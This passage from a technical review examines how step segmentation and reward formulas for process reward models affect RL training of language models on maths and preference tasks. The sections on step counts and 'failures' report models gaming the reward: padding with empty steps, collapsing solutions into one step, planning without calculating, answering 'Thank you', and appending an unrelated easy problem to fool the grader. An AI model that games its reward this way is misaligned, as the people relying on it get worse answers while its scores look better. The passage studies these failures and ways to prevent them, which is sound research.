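$$r^*=\sigma(b)\,(r-c)-\alpha\,\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the step's length in tokens, $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants, and $\sigma(b)$ is the output of a second network trained to follow length, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. They then picked the best of 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scoring each by its lowest step. The correction raised average accuracy on two maths benchmarks from 57.9% to 61.5% and cut the average length of the chosen solutions from 440 to 258. With two weaker models writing the solutions, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points each time.

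The penalty $\alpha\ell$ also makes the score depend on the cut. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, a 100-token step loses 0.1, but each half would lose only 0.05. When the lowest step determines the score, a model could recover 0.05 by adding a line break halfway through its worst step.

In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues found almost no length bias. They had GPT-4o make solutions wordier or terser, checked that the mathematics was unchanged, and measured the change in the PRM's score for the whole solution, which ranges from 0 to 1.

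| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |

Both lengthening and shortening lowered the scores slightly, which is not what a preference for length would produce. But the *CoLD* plot shows scores for steps, while Tiwari and colleagues scored whole solutions, and a bias in favour of long steps might not show up in a minimum or last step score. With the *CoLD* correction, a Qwen2.5-Math PRM's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 45.0% to 49.0%, and the chosen solutions became 44% shorter. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because a length penalty shortens the chosen solutions whether or not the PRM was biased.

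Neither study moved a step boundary. A PRM may react differently to merging two steps than to adding words to one, because only merging gives the step a second conclusion.

### Moving the scoring points

The only known published test that changes where a PRM scores finished solutions and reports the result is a small table in *AdaptiveStep*, from February 2025. Recent evaluations look at other things. *SPRM* (2026), from November, tests whether PRMs can find the first error, give credit for useful steps over redundant ones, and choose among finished solutions. Tiwari and colleagues made eight kinds of edit, but none changes where the steps are cut.

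In the *AdaptiveStep* test, four PRMs each rated 64 solutions per problem by their lowest score at any scoring point, then picked the one with the highest rating. Liu and colleagues ran the test with each PRM's usual scoring points and again with five random positions in the text. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct.

| PRM | Usual scoring points | Accuracy at usual points | Accuracy at random points |
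|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, Llama version | Uncertain tokens | 90.45 | 90.22 |
| AdaptiveStep, Mistral version | Uncertain tokens | 85.82 | 86.96 |
| Math-Shepherd | Line breaks | 86.50 | 86.20 |
| ER-PRM | Line breaks | 88.70 | 87.71 |

The differences range from 0.2 to 1.1 points. The percentages are consistent with the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, so the largest difference is about 15 problems. Liu and colleagues conclude that their PRMs work well at unfamiliar scoring points. The Mistral version did better at random points than at the uncertain tokens it was trained on, which also suggests that those tokens are not especially good places to score a finished solution.

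This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Many of the 64 solutions reach the same answer, so scores can change a great deal without affecting accuracy. In Zheng's comparison of the product and the geometric mean, for example, the chosen solutions often differed but accuracy hardly changed. The *AdaptiveStep* table doesn't report how much individual scores changed or how often a different solution was chosen.

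All four PRMs also learned from attempts to finish the solution, so their scores are values. A value is meaningful at any token, even mid-equation. The test does not show how a PRM that judges correctness behaves when its steps end mid-sentence.

### How often to check during a search

PRMs can also guide a solution while a model is writing it, and the cut then determines when the PRM scores the text. Li and colleagues' method finds the first step with a low score, keeps the text before it, and has the model write new continuations from there. If the steps are long, the method discards more good reasoning along with the error. In the ticket solution, if the second sentence contained an error, the method would discard the first sentence too under the line-break cut. Shorter steps reduce this loss, but the PRM has to produce more scores, each based on less new text.

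Liu and colleagues tried very fine-grained checks in *AdaptiveStep*, using a PRM to choose among the most likely next tokens whenever the model was unsure. The table compares this method with always taking the most likely token, using the Mistral-based solver for both.

| Guide | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No PRM | 77.10 | 25.00 |
| Math-Shepherd (line breaks) | 75.66 | 27.60 |
| ER-PRM (line breaks) | 75.13 | 27.80 |
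| AdaptiveStep, Mistral version | 77.33 | 26.80 |
| AdaptiveStep, Llama version | 79.53 | 28.60 |

On GSM8K, the PRMs trained at line breaks made the solver slightly worse, while those trained at uncertain tokens improved it. This could be because a PRM does best at the kind of position it was trained on. On MATH500, though, both line-break PRMs beat the Mistral version of AdaptiveStep. The PRMs also differ in their training data and underlying models, so the cut is only one possible cause of the gaps.

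*Believe Your Model* compared double line breaks with high-entropy tokens as places for a model to check its confidence during a solution. The choice clearly affected running time, mainly by changing how often the model stopped to reflect.

### Different cuts during training

Ding and colleagues changed the cut during training, and the effect was far larger. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score the pieces of each solution. Every token in a piece with score $r$ gets

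$$\frac{r-0.5}{0.289}$$

plus an adjustment for whether the final answer was right. The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. The three versions of the method differed only in where they cut the solutions.

| Training method | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Random cuts | 2.4% |
| Pieces of equal length | 29.8% |
| Cuts at entropy peaks | 64.4% |
| GRPO, no step scores | 61.2% |

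Ding and colleagues suggest that random and equal cuts put correct and incorrect reasoning into the same piece, so training rewards or punishes both. If a correct passage scores 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, their tokens get +1.38 and −1.04 when the passages are scored separately. If one piece contains both passages and scores 0.2, the correct passage's tokens also get −1.04.

That mechanism is real, but it can't explain the whole table. Equal-length cuts ignore meaning just as random cuts do, yet they scored 27 points higher. With at most six pieces per solution, cuts at entropy peaks must often mix good and bad reasoning too. Both poor results are also below the 49.8% that the same model scores without this training when its prompt contains four worked examples, so training on these cuts damaged the model.

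The method seems fragile in general. When Ding and colleagues kept the entropy cuts but standardised the step scores with each group's mean and spread, accuracy reached 64.0% and then fell to nearly zero from the sixth epoch (pass through the training data) onwards. Bad cuts may have set off a similar collapse. The paper reports only one figure for each cut, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

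Random scoring points made little difference in *AdaptiveStep* but did serious harm here. One possible reason is that *AdaptiveStep* used the scores to choose among finished solutions, which needs only a rough ranking. Ding and colleagues used them in training, where each score goes to particular tokens, so a misplaced boundary credits the wrong ones. The type of PRM could also matter. Those in *AdaptiveStep* estimate value, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B detects errors, a task that suffers more when a piece stops halfway through a calculation. Repeating Ding and colleagues' three cuts with a value-based PRM would separate the two explanations.

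## Do models learn to write more or fewer steps for the reward?

Models learn to write more or fewer steps depending on the reward formula. The policy usually writes its own step markers, so it can change the number of steps without changing the reasoning. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues cite studies in which models added correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote extremely few, without getting more answers right.

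In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found that step counts rose under one reward formula and collapsed under another. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model to put each step between a pair of tags, then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems. A PRM wrote an assessment of each step, marked the step correct or incorrect, and ended with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. The reward did not use the true answers. The model, problems and PRM were the same under both formulas, which is good evidence that the formula caused the difference.

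### Paying for the share of correct steps

One of the formulas mixes the share of correct steps with the verdict:

$$r = 0.4\cdot\frac{k}{n}+0.6\cdot y$$

Here the PRM marks $k$ of $n$ steps correct, and $y$ is 1 for a "yes" verdict and 0 for a "no". The reward and the average number of steps both rose steadily during training, an effect Rahman and colleagues call step inflation.

They print two solutions to one problem, which asks for the sum of all number bases $b$ above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model solved it in 19 steps after 80 training updates and in 39 steps after 270, reaching the correct answer, 70, both times. The earlier solution converts 97 to $9b+7$ in one step, while the later one takes three steps to introduce the number, write it as $9\cdot b+7$, and simplify that to $9b+7$.

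Extra steps like these reduce the penalty for each wrong step. One wrong step lowers the reward by $0.4/n$, which is 0.021 in a 19-step solution and 0.010 in a 39-step one. The 29th step of the longer solution wrongly lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16. If the PRM marks only that step wrong, the solution receives 0.990, whereas a 19-step solution with one wrong step receives 0.979.

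Even a difference of 0.011 matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose all 16 solutions to a problem get a "yes" and have one wrong step each, and half of them have 19 steps and half 39. The standard deviation is then 0.005, so the long solutions get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. A right-or-wrong reward would produce the same advantages in a group with eight right and eight wrong answers. Extra steps stop increasing the reward only when the PRM finds no errors, because a flawless solution gets a reward of 1 at any length.

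Rahman and colleagues don't plot step counts for a reward based on the verdict alone, so some of the growth might have happened anyway. But Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect in *Beyond Correctness* when they added the average of the PRM's step scores to a reward for the correct final answer. Responses grew uncontrollably, and the researchers conclude that the model was writing wordy, repetitive steps to raise the average. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, in percent.

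| Starting model | Answer reward only | Plus average step score | PRM used as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 |

In the last column, the PRM only helps to choose which sampled solutions to train on. Among solutions with a correct answer, the method keeps those with the highest average step score, after subtracting a penalty from the score of any solution with a single step or too many. The penalty is there because selecting for high averages could also select padded solutions.

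### Dividing by the number of steps

*RL Tango* (2025) introduced a reward designed to remove any bias towards a particular number of steps. In a solution with $K$ steps, each correct step earns $1/K$ and each incorrect one $-1/K$, so a fully correct solution earns 1 however many steps it has. When Rahman and colleagues weighted this reward at 20% and the verdict at 80%, the model began to pack whole solutions into one tagged step, a behavior they call step reduction.

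They explain that a single step earns the full reward of 1, while several steps earn diluted rewards. That can't be the whole explanation, because the diluted rewards still add up to 1. The bias comes from the next part of the calculation. The method pools the step rewards of all solutions in the group, subtracts their mean $\mu$ from each one, and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Each token then receives the sum of the results from its own step onwards. For the first step of a fully correct solution, this sum is

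$$\frac{1-K\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The formula subtracts $\mu$ once per step, so every extra step lowers the sum when $\mu$ is positive. Suppose two solutions are fully correct, one with a single step of reward 1 and the other with four steps of reward 0.25 each. The five rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The single step gets (1 − 0.4)/0.3 = +2. The first step of the four-step solution gets (1 − 4 × 0.4)/0.3 = −2, even though nothing in that solution is wrong.

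The single tag could also protect the step reward from mistakes later in the solution. The PRM still split the tag's contents into several pieces for checking, but it usually marked the first piece correct, which was enough for a positive step reward. Later mistakes could still affect the verdict.

*RL Tango* itself reports large gains from the same step reward. After 200 updates, its model averaged 46.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO. Its method lowers the weight of the step reward from 0.1 to 0.001 during training to limit reward hacking, bases the rest of the reward on true answers, and trains the PRM alongside the policy. Any of these may have kept the model from collapsing.

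Cheng and colleagues ran into the same bias when choosing a baseline for their PRM rewards. They tried subtracting the average reward per step in the other solutions to the same problem from the reward at each step. If this baseline is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.8, a solution with two steps ends up with 0.6 and one with eight steps ends up with 0.

Cheng and colleagues split solutions into steps at double line breaks, and the model learned to avoid these breaks and write one very long step. In one example, asked for the median to the base of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32, it wrote a long calculation with no double line breaks and arrived at √545, or about 23.3. The correct answer is 30. Cheng and colleagues removed the bias toward fewer steps by averaging over tokens instead of steps and dividing by the maximum allowed length, which is the same for every solution.

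### Using step verdicts without counting steps

Rahman and colleagues also tried a method they call Selective Advantage, which doesn't average or sum over steps. It starts from the solution's GRPO advantage, which is based on the verdict. If the advantage is positive, only tokens in steps marked correct keep it, and if it is negative, only tokens in steps marked incorrect do. All other tokens get zero, so training doesn't punish good steps in a failed solution or reward bad steps in a successful one.

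Step counts still grew without limit unless the researchers added a step penalty. They explain that the PRM struggled with long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong. The formula therefore penalizes long failed solutions less. If a failed solution has ten steps of equal length and the PRM marks three wrong, 30% of its tokens receive the penalty. If it has 40 such steps and the PRM still marks three wrong, the share is 7.5%. Because the training objective averages over the tokens of each solution, the total penalty also falls to a quarter.

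The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Selective Advantage | 44.0% |
| Verdict plus step rewards divided by step count | 41.19% |
| Verdict alone | 41.13% |
| Verdict plus share of correct steps | Lowest of the four PRM rewards |
| True answers, no PRM | 38% |

The figures for the first two rewards presumably come from runs with a step penalty, since Rahman and colleagues say the runaway versions had none. They don't give the penalty's formula or size, or the accuracy without it.

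Selective Advantage's lead is also uncertain. In the paper's main results, the model trained on the verdict alone averages 45.1% on the same three benchmarks, 4 points higher than in this comparison. That difference is larger than the gap between the two best rewards. Each AIME contest also has only 30 problems. Rewarding the verdict alone worked about as well as dividing the step rewards by step count, and it doesn't directly reward the policy for changing the number of steps.

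### Adding up step scores

Summing positive step scores gives the strongest incentive to add steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems. The model received 5 points for a correct final answer and a PRM score of up to 1 for each step, so six easy steps could earn more than the correct answer.

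The number of steps and the length of solutions both rose sharply. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (reward 0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), followed by a long series of single words and emoji. "Step nothing" received 0.13. The rewards totaled 146.42, which requires at least 140 steps. Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Training on correct answers alone raised it to 30.6%.

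Cheng and colleagues saw a related failure with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. Training on summed step scores collapsed after 25 updates, and after 80 the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, below its starting average of 39.5%. Their PRM gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to steps that got the calculation wrong, so the model learned to plan without solving. Given a trigonometric sum to evaluate, it wrote seven steps with headings, ending with an instruction to add up the results, but never calculated anything.

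### Clipping and differences

Gao and colleagues propose two ways to stop extra steps from paying. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $r_k$ and caps the result at zero:

$$\min(r_k-\eta,\,0).$$

Good steps then earn nothing and poor ones lose reward. The second, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the next step's score:

$$r_k-r_{k+1}\quad\text{for } k<K-1.$$

The second-to-last step receives its own score, and the last step receives no step reward because the final answer already covers it. The sum of the step rewards telescopes to $r_1$, the score of the first step.

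If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, adding ten empty steps that score 0.8 each raises the plain sum from 2.3 to 10.3. The total stays at −0.1 under Clip with $\eta = 0.7$, and at 0.9 under Delta.

Clip can only take reward away, so it mildly favours solutions with fewer steps. Under Delta, the total step reward equals the first step's score, so it depends on where the first step ends but not on how the rest of the solution is divided. A solution written as a single step gets no step reward.

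| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Plus summed PRM scores (first epoch) | 11.16% |
| Plus standardised PRM scores (second epoch) | 29.66% |
| Plus standardised PRM scores (fifth epoch) | 12.36% |
| Plus Clip | 30.30% |
| Plus Delta | 30.68% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

Both methods prevented the damage, but the step scores then added little. When Gao and colleagues had six Qwen models always output the most likely token, combining Clip and Delta changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone. When they sampled answers at random instead, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points.

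Simpler corrections, such as dividing the rewards by the number of steps or subtracting a penalty for each step, can fail. Gao and colleagues took a finished solution and repeated its last sentence. With enough repetitions, the padded version still scored higher than the original under either correction. The penalty also failed to stop gains from repeating a middle step or adding lines such as "Step done."

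Rewarding changes in progress also helped agents that work with images. In *ViStep-RL*, agents fully completed 25.8% of 500 test tasks when rewarded for each change in progress, compared with 22.6% when rewarded for the level of progress at every step.

### Training on the worst step

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, step $t$ receives

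$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w,\\ 0 & t>w.\end{cases}$$

All steps up to the worst one share its score, since they led to it, and later steps receive nothing. To avoid rewriting their training code, Cheng and colleagues approximate this rule by reweighting the scores and then summing as usual:

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i.$$

The fraction is a softmax, a set of positive weights that add up to 1, and here the lowest scores get the largest weights. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the lowest-scoring step and the sum approaches the minimum score.

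The next table shows these rules applied to a real solution from their training run. Steps 1 to 3 plan the solution and steps 4 to 9 carry it out. Every column except the PRM scores shows the credit each step receives before the baseline is applied.

| Step | PRM score | Sum | Exact minimum | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
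| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The sum makes all three planning steps more likely, even though the solution fails. The minimum makes every step up to the worst one less likely, much as a reward for the final answer would.

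The softmax approximation to the minimum is insensitive to extra steps only at low temperatures. Suppose the model adds ten more planning steps that score 0.97 each. The total rises from 2.54 to 12.24 under the sum and stays at −0.70 under the exact minimum. With the softmax at $T=1$, it rises from −0.14 to +0.20, so padding changes the total from a penalty to a reward. At $T=0.1$, the setting Cheng and colleagues used for training, the total barely changes. In their tests, average accuracy was 45.6% at $T=0.1$ and 42.8% at both $T=0.01$ and $T=1$. They don't report whether the models trained at $T=1$ wrote more steps.

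With the minimum, training on PRM scores alone stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The best saved version averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks, slightly above the 48.3% achieved by training on true answers. After about 270 updates, the PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

### Failures that a different cut would not fix

By that point the model had begun to answer maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues list this as a case of extremely few steps, but the segmentation isn't the main cause. We can check this by dividing the same text into different steps and scoring it again. Merging the 39 steps of the number-base solution into 19, or splitting the triangle solution at its line breaks, would remove the advantage the model gained, but "Thank you" has no reasoning to split or merge.

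Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the PRM, which scores each step without access to what follows, so the score can't reflect that the solution ends there. Taking the minimum step score doesn't help, because a solution with no mathematics contains no mathematical error to lower it.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives evidence that the PRM's training labels matter too. A model trained only on the scores of a conventional PRM developed the same zero-step behaviour. The trivial answers disappeared when the researchers trained another PRM on the same PRM800K solutions but replaced the original step labels with labels from an unsupervised PRM.

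Rahman and colleagues found a different failure when they based the reward on the verdict without checking the solution's format. After failing a problem, the model appended an unrelated one that it could solve, and the PRM judged that one instead. In one case, the model answered 2.5 to a question about a walk, where the right answer was 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and received full marks. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy fell to nearly zero. A reward model that gave only a final verdict failed in the same way after about 400 updates, so step verdicts can't be the cause. The researchers fixed the problem by requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it.

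When Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues trained models on the sum of step scores, the models gained reward from useless steps for two reasons. The PRMs wrongly gave these steps positive scores, and summing the scores rewarded the models for each additional useless step. Merging these steps into one would remove most of the gain but not the scoring error.

To prevent the "Thank you" answers, Cheng and colleagues added a reward for the correct answer on 800 of their 8,000 problems. Training then stayed stable, and average accuracy rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four, the average rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. Two other Qwen models gained 2 and 3 points.

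Training with the summed reward collapsed after 25 updates, with or without true answers. Cheng and colleagues also ran training with true answers and twice the weight on the PRM scores. After 360 updates, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five more updates. Giving zero reward to solutions that a repetition detector caught didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

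## Do rewards on sentences or learned segments work better than rewards on tokens or whole responses?

Rewarding units of a few words to a sentence often works better than rewarding single tokens or whole responses, but the advantage over whole responses can be small after controlling for answer length. In this research, developers choose the unit to help the policy learn. Most of the rewards come from human preferences between whole responses, which don't suggest a unit the way a list of claims or a worked solution does.

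### Three units in one reward

In 2023, Wu and colleagues trained a question-answering model with a combination of rewards for the relevance of parts of sentences, the factuality of sentences and the completeness of whole answers, weighted 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Two annotators agreed on relevance for 83% of sentence parts, on factual errors for 92% of sentences, and on completeness for 85% of answers.

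Annotators preferred this model's answers in 30.5% of comparisons with a model trained on an ordinary preference reward, preferred the other model's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. The two models also learned from different kinds of feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit. The completeness scorer picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the ordinary reward model. Both score whole answers, so judging only completeness seems to have helped even without a smaller unit.

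In this experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the reward weights and kept the segmentation units fixed. Cutting the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer. Removing the relevance reward made them 76% longer, as the model copied passages from its reference material. Removing the factuality reward made them 23% shorter.

Summing rewards over segments can explain this. The trained model's sentences passed the factuality check 82% of the time, so an extra sentence of the same quality added about 0.32 to the total reward on average. Parts of sentences passed the relevance check only 51% of the time, so an extra one added almost nothing. The factuality reward therefore encouraged longer responses, while the relevance reward limited their length.

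Mixing units also makes the reward depend on punctuation. A true but irrelevant sentence without a comma earns 0.5 for factuality and loses 0.3 for relevance, which totals +0.2. Adding a comma splits it into two irrelevant parts, so it loses 0.6 for relevance and totals −0.1. The published results include answer lengths but not punctuation, so we can't tell from them whether the model learned to avoid commas.

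A second experiment comes closer to testing the effect of the unit alone. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and a classifier rated the toxicity of its output from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward at the end. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. These rewards add up to the overall drop in toxicity, so both versions received the same total up to a constant and differed only in where the rewards were placed.

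| Training | Toxicity (worst of four samples) | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Wu and colleagues tuned the two versions separately and chose a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model in the sentence version (0.1 against 0.3). A weaker penalty lowers toxicity by itself, which may explain some of the gap. But it normally makes text less fluent, and the sentence version was more fluent, so rewarding each sentence probably did help. The texts had at most 48 tokens, enough for only a few sentences.

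### Segments cut where the model is unsure

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, train a reward model for short segments without any segment labels. Their segmenter uses the same idea as the uncertainty-based cuts for reasoning steps. Token $y_i$ starts a new segment if

$$\mathcal H\big(\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big)>c,$$

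where $\mathcal H$ is entropy, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning and $c$ is a cut-off, usually 1.75. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.75 is about the uncertainty of a choice between six equally likely tokens. The reasoning behind the rule is that a model can usually predict how a phrase continues but not how the next one begins.

The training data contain pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred. The reward model scores each of the $T$ segments in a response, averages the scores into $e(x,y)$, and learns by minimising

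$$-\log\sigma\big(e(x,y^w)-e(x,y^l)\big),$$

where $y^w$ is the preferred response, $y^l$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the sigmoid. If the preferred response has segment scores of 1 and 3 and the rejected one has three scores of 1, the averages are 2 and 1, and the model gives the human choice a probability of 73%. Training raises that probability by adjusting the segment scores. Yin and colleagues chose the mean after reading examples from the data, and warn that other datasets may need another rule. They did not test a sum or a minimum.

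When they train the policy, however, they add the segment rewards up, which can pay for extra segments. They first standardise each reward by its position $p=t/T$, the segment's number divided by the number of segments:

$$\frac{r_t-\text{Mean}(p)}{\text{Std}(p)},\qquad \text{Mean}(p)=w_\mu\log p+b_\mu,$$

with a similar line for the standard deviation. A typical segment then earns about zero wherever it stands. Position matters because responses often open with a greeting or another phrase that scores low. Subtracting one overall mean would punish those openings, and Yin and colleagues say this produces an "impolite" model. It may also overpay later segments, and so encourage the model to keep writing.

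Their ablation fits that reading. With no standardisation, or with either of two versions that use a single mean, answers grew from 2,257 characters to between 2,420 and 2,551, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 31.1% to between 17.3% and 20.3%. That win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with reference answers, and it adjusts for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

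The main comparison trains a separate reward model for each segmentation unit, then uses each reward model to train a policy. All of these models start from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi3-mini. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult requests, and its win rate here is not adjusted for response length.

| Unit | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
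| No training | 18.9% | 14.4% | 1,473 | 25.1% |
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 | 27.2% |
| Learned segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
| "Sentence" | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 | 32.8% |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 | 31.3% |

Sentence rewards beat whole-response rewards by almost 4 points on raw win rate but lose by 1.5 points on length-adjusted win rate. These "sentences" also end at commas, colons and semicolons, so many are really clauses. Learned-segment rewards also had the highest length-adjusted win rate with two other starting models. They beat token rewards by 3.7 points with one and by only 1.3 with the other, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

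Two hybrid setups help locate the source of the gain. When the segment reward model gave only one averaged reward, at the end of the response, the adjusted win rate was 27.2%, about the same as for an ordinary whole-response reward, so the benefit seems to come from giving the policy rewards along the way. An ordinary reward model learns only from complete responses and scores unfinished ones unreliably. When it scored the segments instead, the win rate dropped to 14.4%, below the untrained model, and answers shrank to 691 characters.

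The way a segment's reward reaches its tokens matters as well:

| Placement | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 26.0% | 2,666 | 39.1% |
| Split evenly among the tokens | 31.1% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
| Full reward on every token | 26.3% | 1,795 | 23.0% |

All three rows use the same unit and reward model, yet answer length varies more among them than it did between units. The first two placements give a response the same total reward. The third counts a segment's reward once per token, so a bad segment of 20 tokens lowers the total 20 times as much. Yin and colleagues found that long responses usually contained a few very negative segments, which explains why this placement discouraged long responses.

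They also show an answer about the causes of earthquakes that repeats its last sentence several times. The segment reward model gave the repeats consistently low rewards, while the token-level model still gave high rewards to some tokens inside them, even in the second repeat. This is a single chosen example. Part of the advantage may come from the segmenter, because repeated text is easy to predict, so an entropy rule should make few cuts in it and the repeats should receive few rewards.

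### Sentences with learned weights

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, use whole sentences, which they find with the neural splitter SaT. Their reward model reads a score at the end of each sentence. That score reflects everything up to that point, so they define the reward of sentence $c_i$ as the change it makes:

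$$\hat r(c_i)=r(x,c_1,\dots,c_i)-r(x,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}).$$

A plain sum of these rewards telescopes to the score of the whole response, so training on preferences would produce an ordinary reward model. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by giving each sentence a learned weight $w_i$. The weights add up to 1 and are meant to be larger where the text so far is closer in meaning to the full response.

With the weights, the total again depends on how the text is segmented. Suppose the running score starts at 0 and goes to 2, 3 and 1. The sentence rewards are +2, +1 and −2, which sum to 1. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the weighted total is −0.3. If the segmenter merged the first two sentences into one segment with a reward of +3 and a weight of 0.5, the weighted total would be +0.5.

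On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models score the better of two responses higher, the sentence model was 2.7 points more accurate than a whole-response model. The researchers then used the sentence model to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which they compared with competing models on AlpacaEval. A win rate above 50% means the sentence-trained model did better.

| Rival's training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
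|---|---|---|
| Whole-response reward | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token reward | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Whole-response reward model scoring each sentence | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Sentence reward model giving one final score | 55.8% | 53.4% |

Controlling for length removes most of the lead over the whole-response reward. With 805 prompts, chance alone moves a win rate by about 1.8 points, so 51.4% is close to a tie. Controlling for length widens the lead over the token reward, which suggests that the token-trained model wrote the longest answers. As in Yin and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary reward model did badly when it had to score incomplete responses.

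Qiu and colleagues also tested simpler scoring rules, in a version without the special marker they normally add after each sentence. Averaging the running scores gave the highest raw win rate against the whole-response reward, 57.6% compared with 54.9% for their own rule. With length control, their own rule did better, at 52.2% compared with 49.8% for averaging.

### Changing the unit of credit and keeping the reward

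The unit can also determine how training distributes a reward that covers the whole response. PPO, a common training algorithm, uses a second network called a critic to predict the remaining reward at each token. It then makes a token more likely if the result was better than predicted, and less likely if it was worse. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) groups tokens into blocks and has PPO treat each block as one decision. The reward model still gives one score per response.

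Chai and colleagues compared ordinary PPO, which uses single tokens, with versions that use blocks of 3, 5 or 10 tokens or the whole response. Every block size earned a higher reward than single tokens. The whole response did best for summaries, and blocks of 10 did best for dialogue. The reference summaries average only about 35 tokens, so treating one as a single decision loses less than it would in a long answer. GPT-4 rated the summaries from blocks of 5 highest. This is weak evidence, because for the smaller model, GPT-4 and human judges agreed on only 58% of the 50 pairs of summaries they both compared.

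The position of the cuts mattered little. Blocks of random length did about as well as blocks of fixed length, and both earned more reward than blocks that followed grammatical phrases. Yin and colleagues credit their results to segments that are complete in meaning, but their reward model has to score each segment. Chai and colleagues' reward model always takes the full response as input, so the blocks don't need to make sense alone.

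*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides each solution into segments, placing a cut after a fixed number of tokens to which the model gave a low probability. Instead of using a critic, it estimates the value at each cut from nine attempts to finish the solution. A segment's credit is the change in value from its start to its end. The experiments use maths problems with a right-or-wrong reward, so the results bear on credit assignment and not on human preferences.

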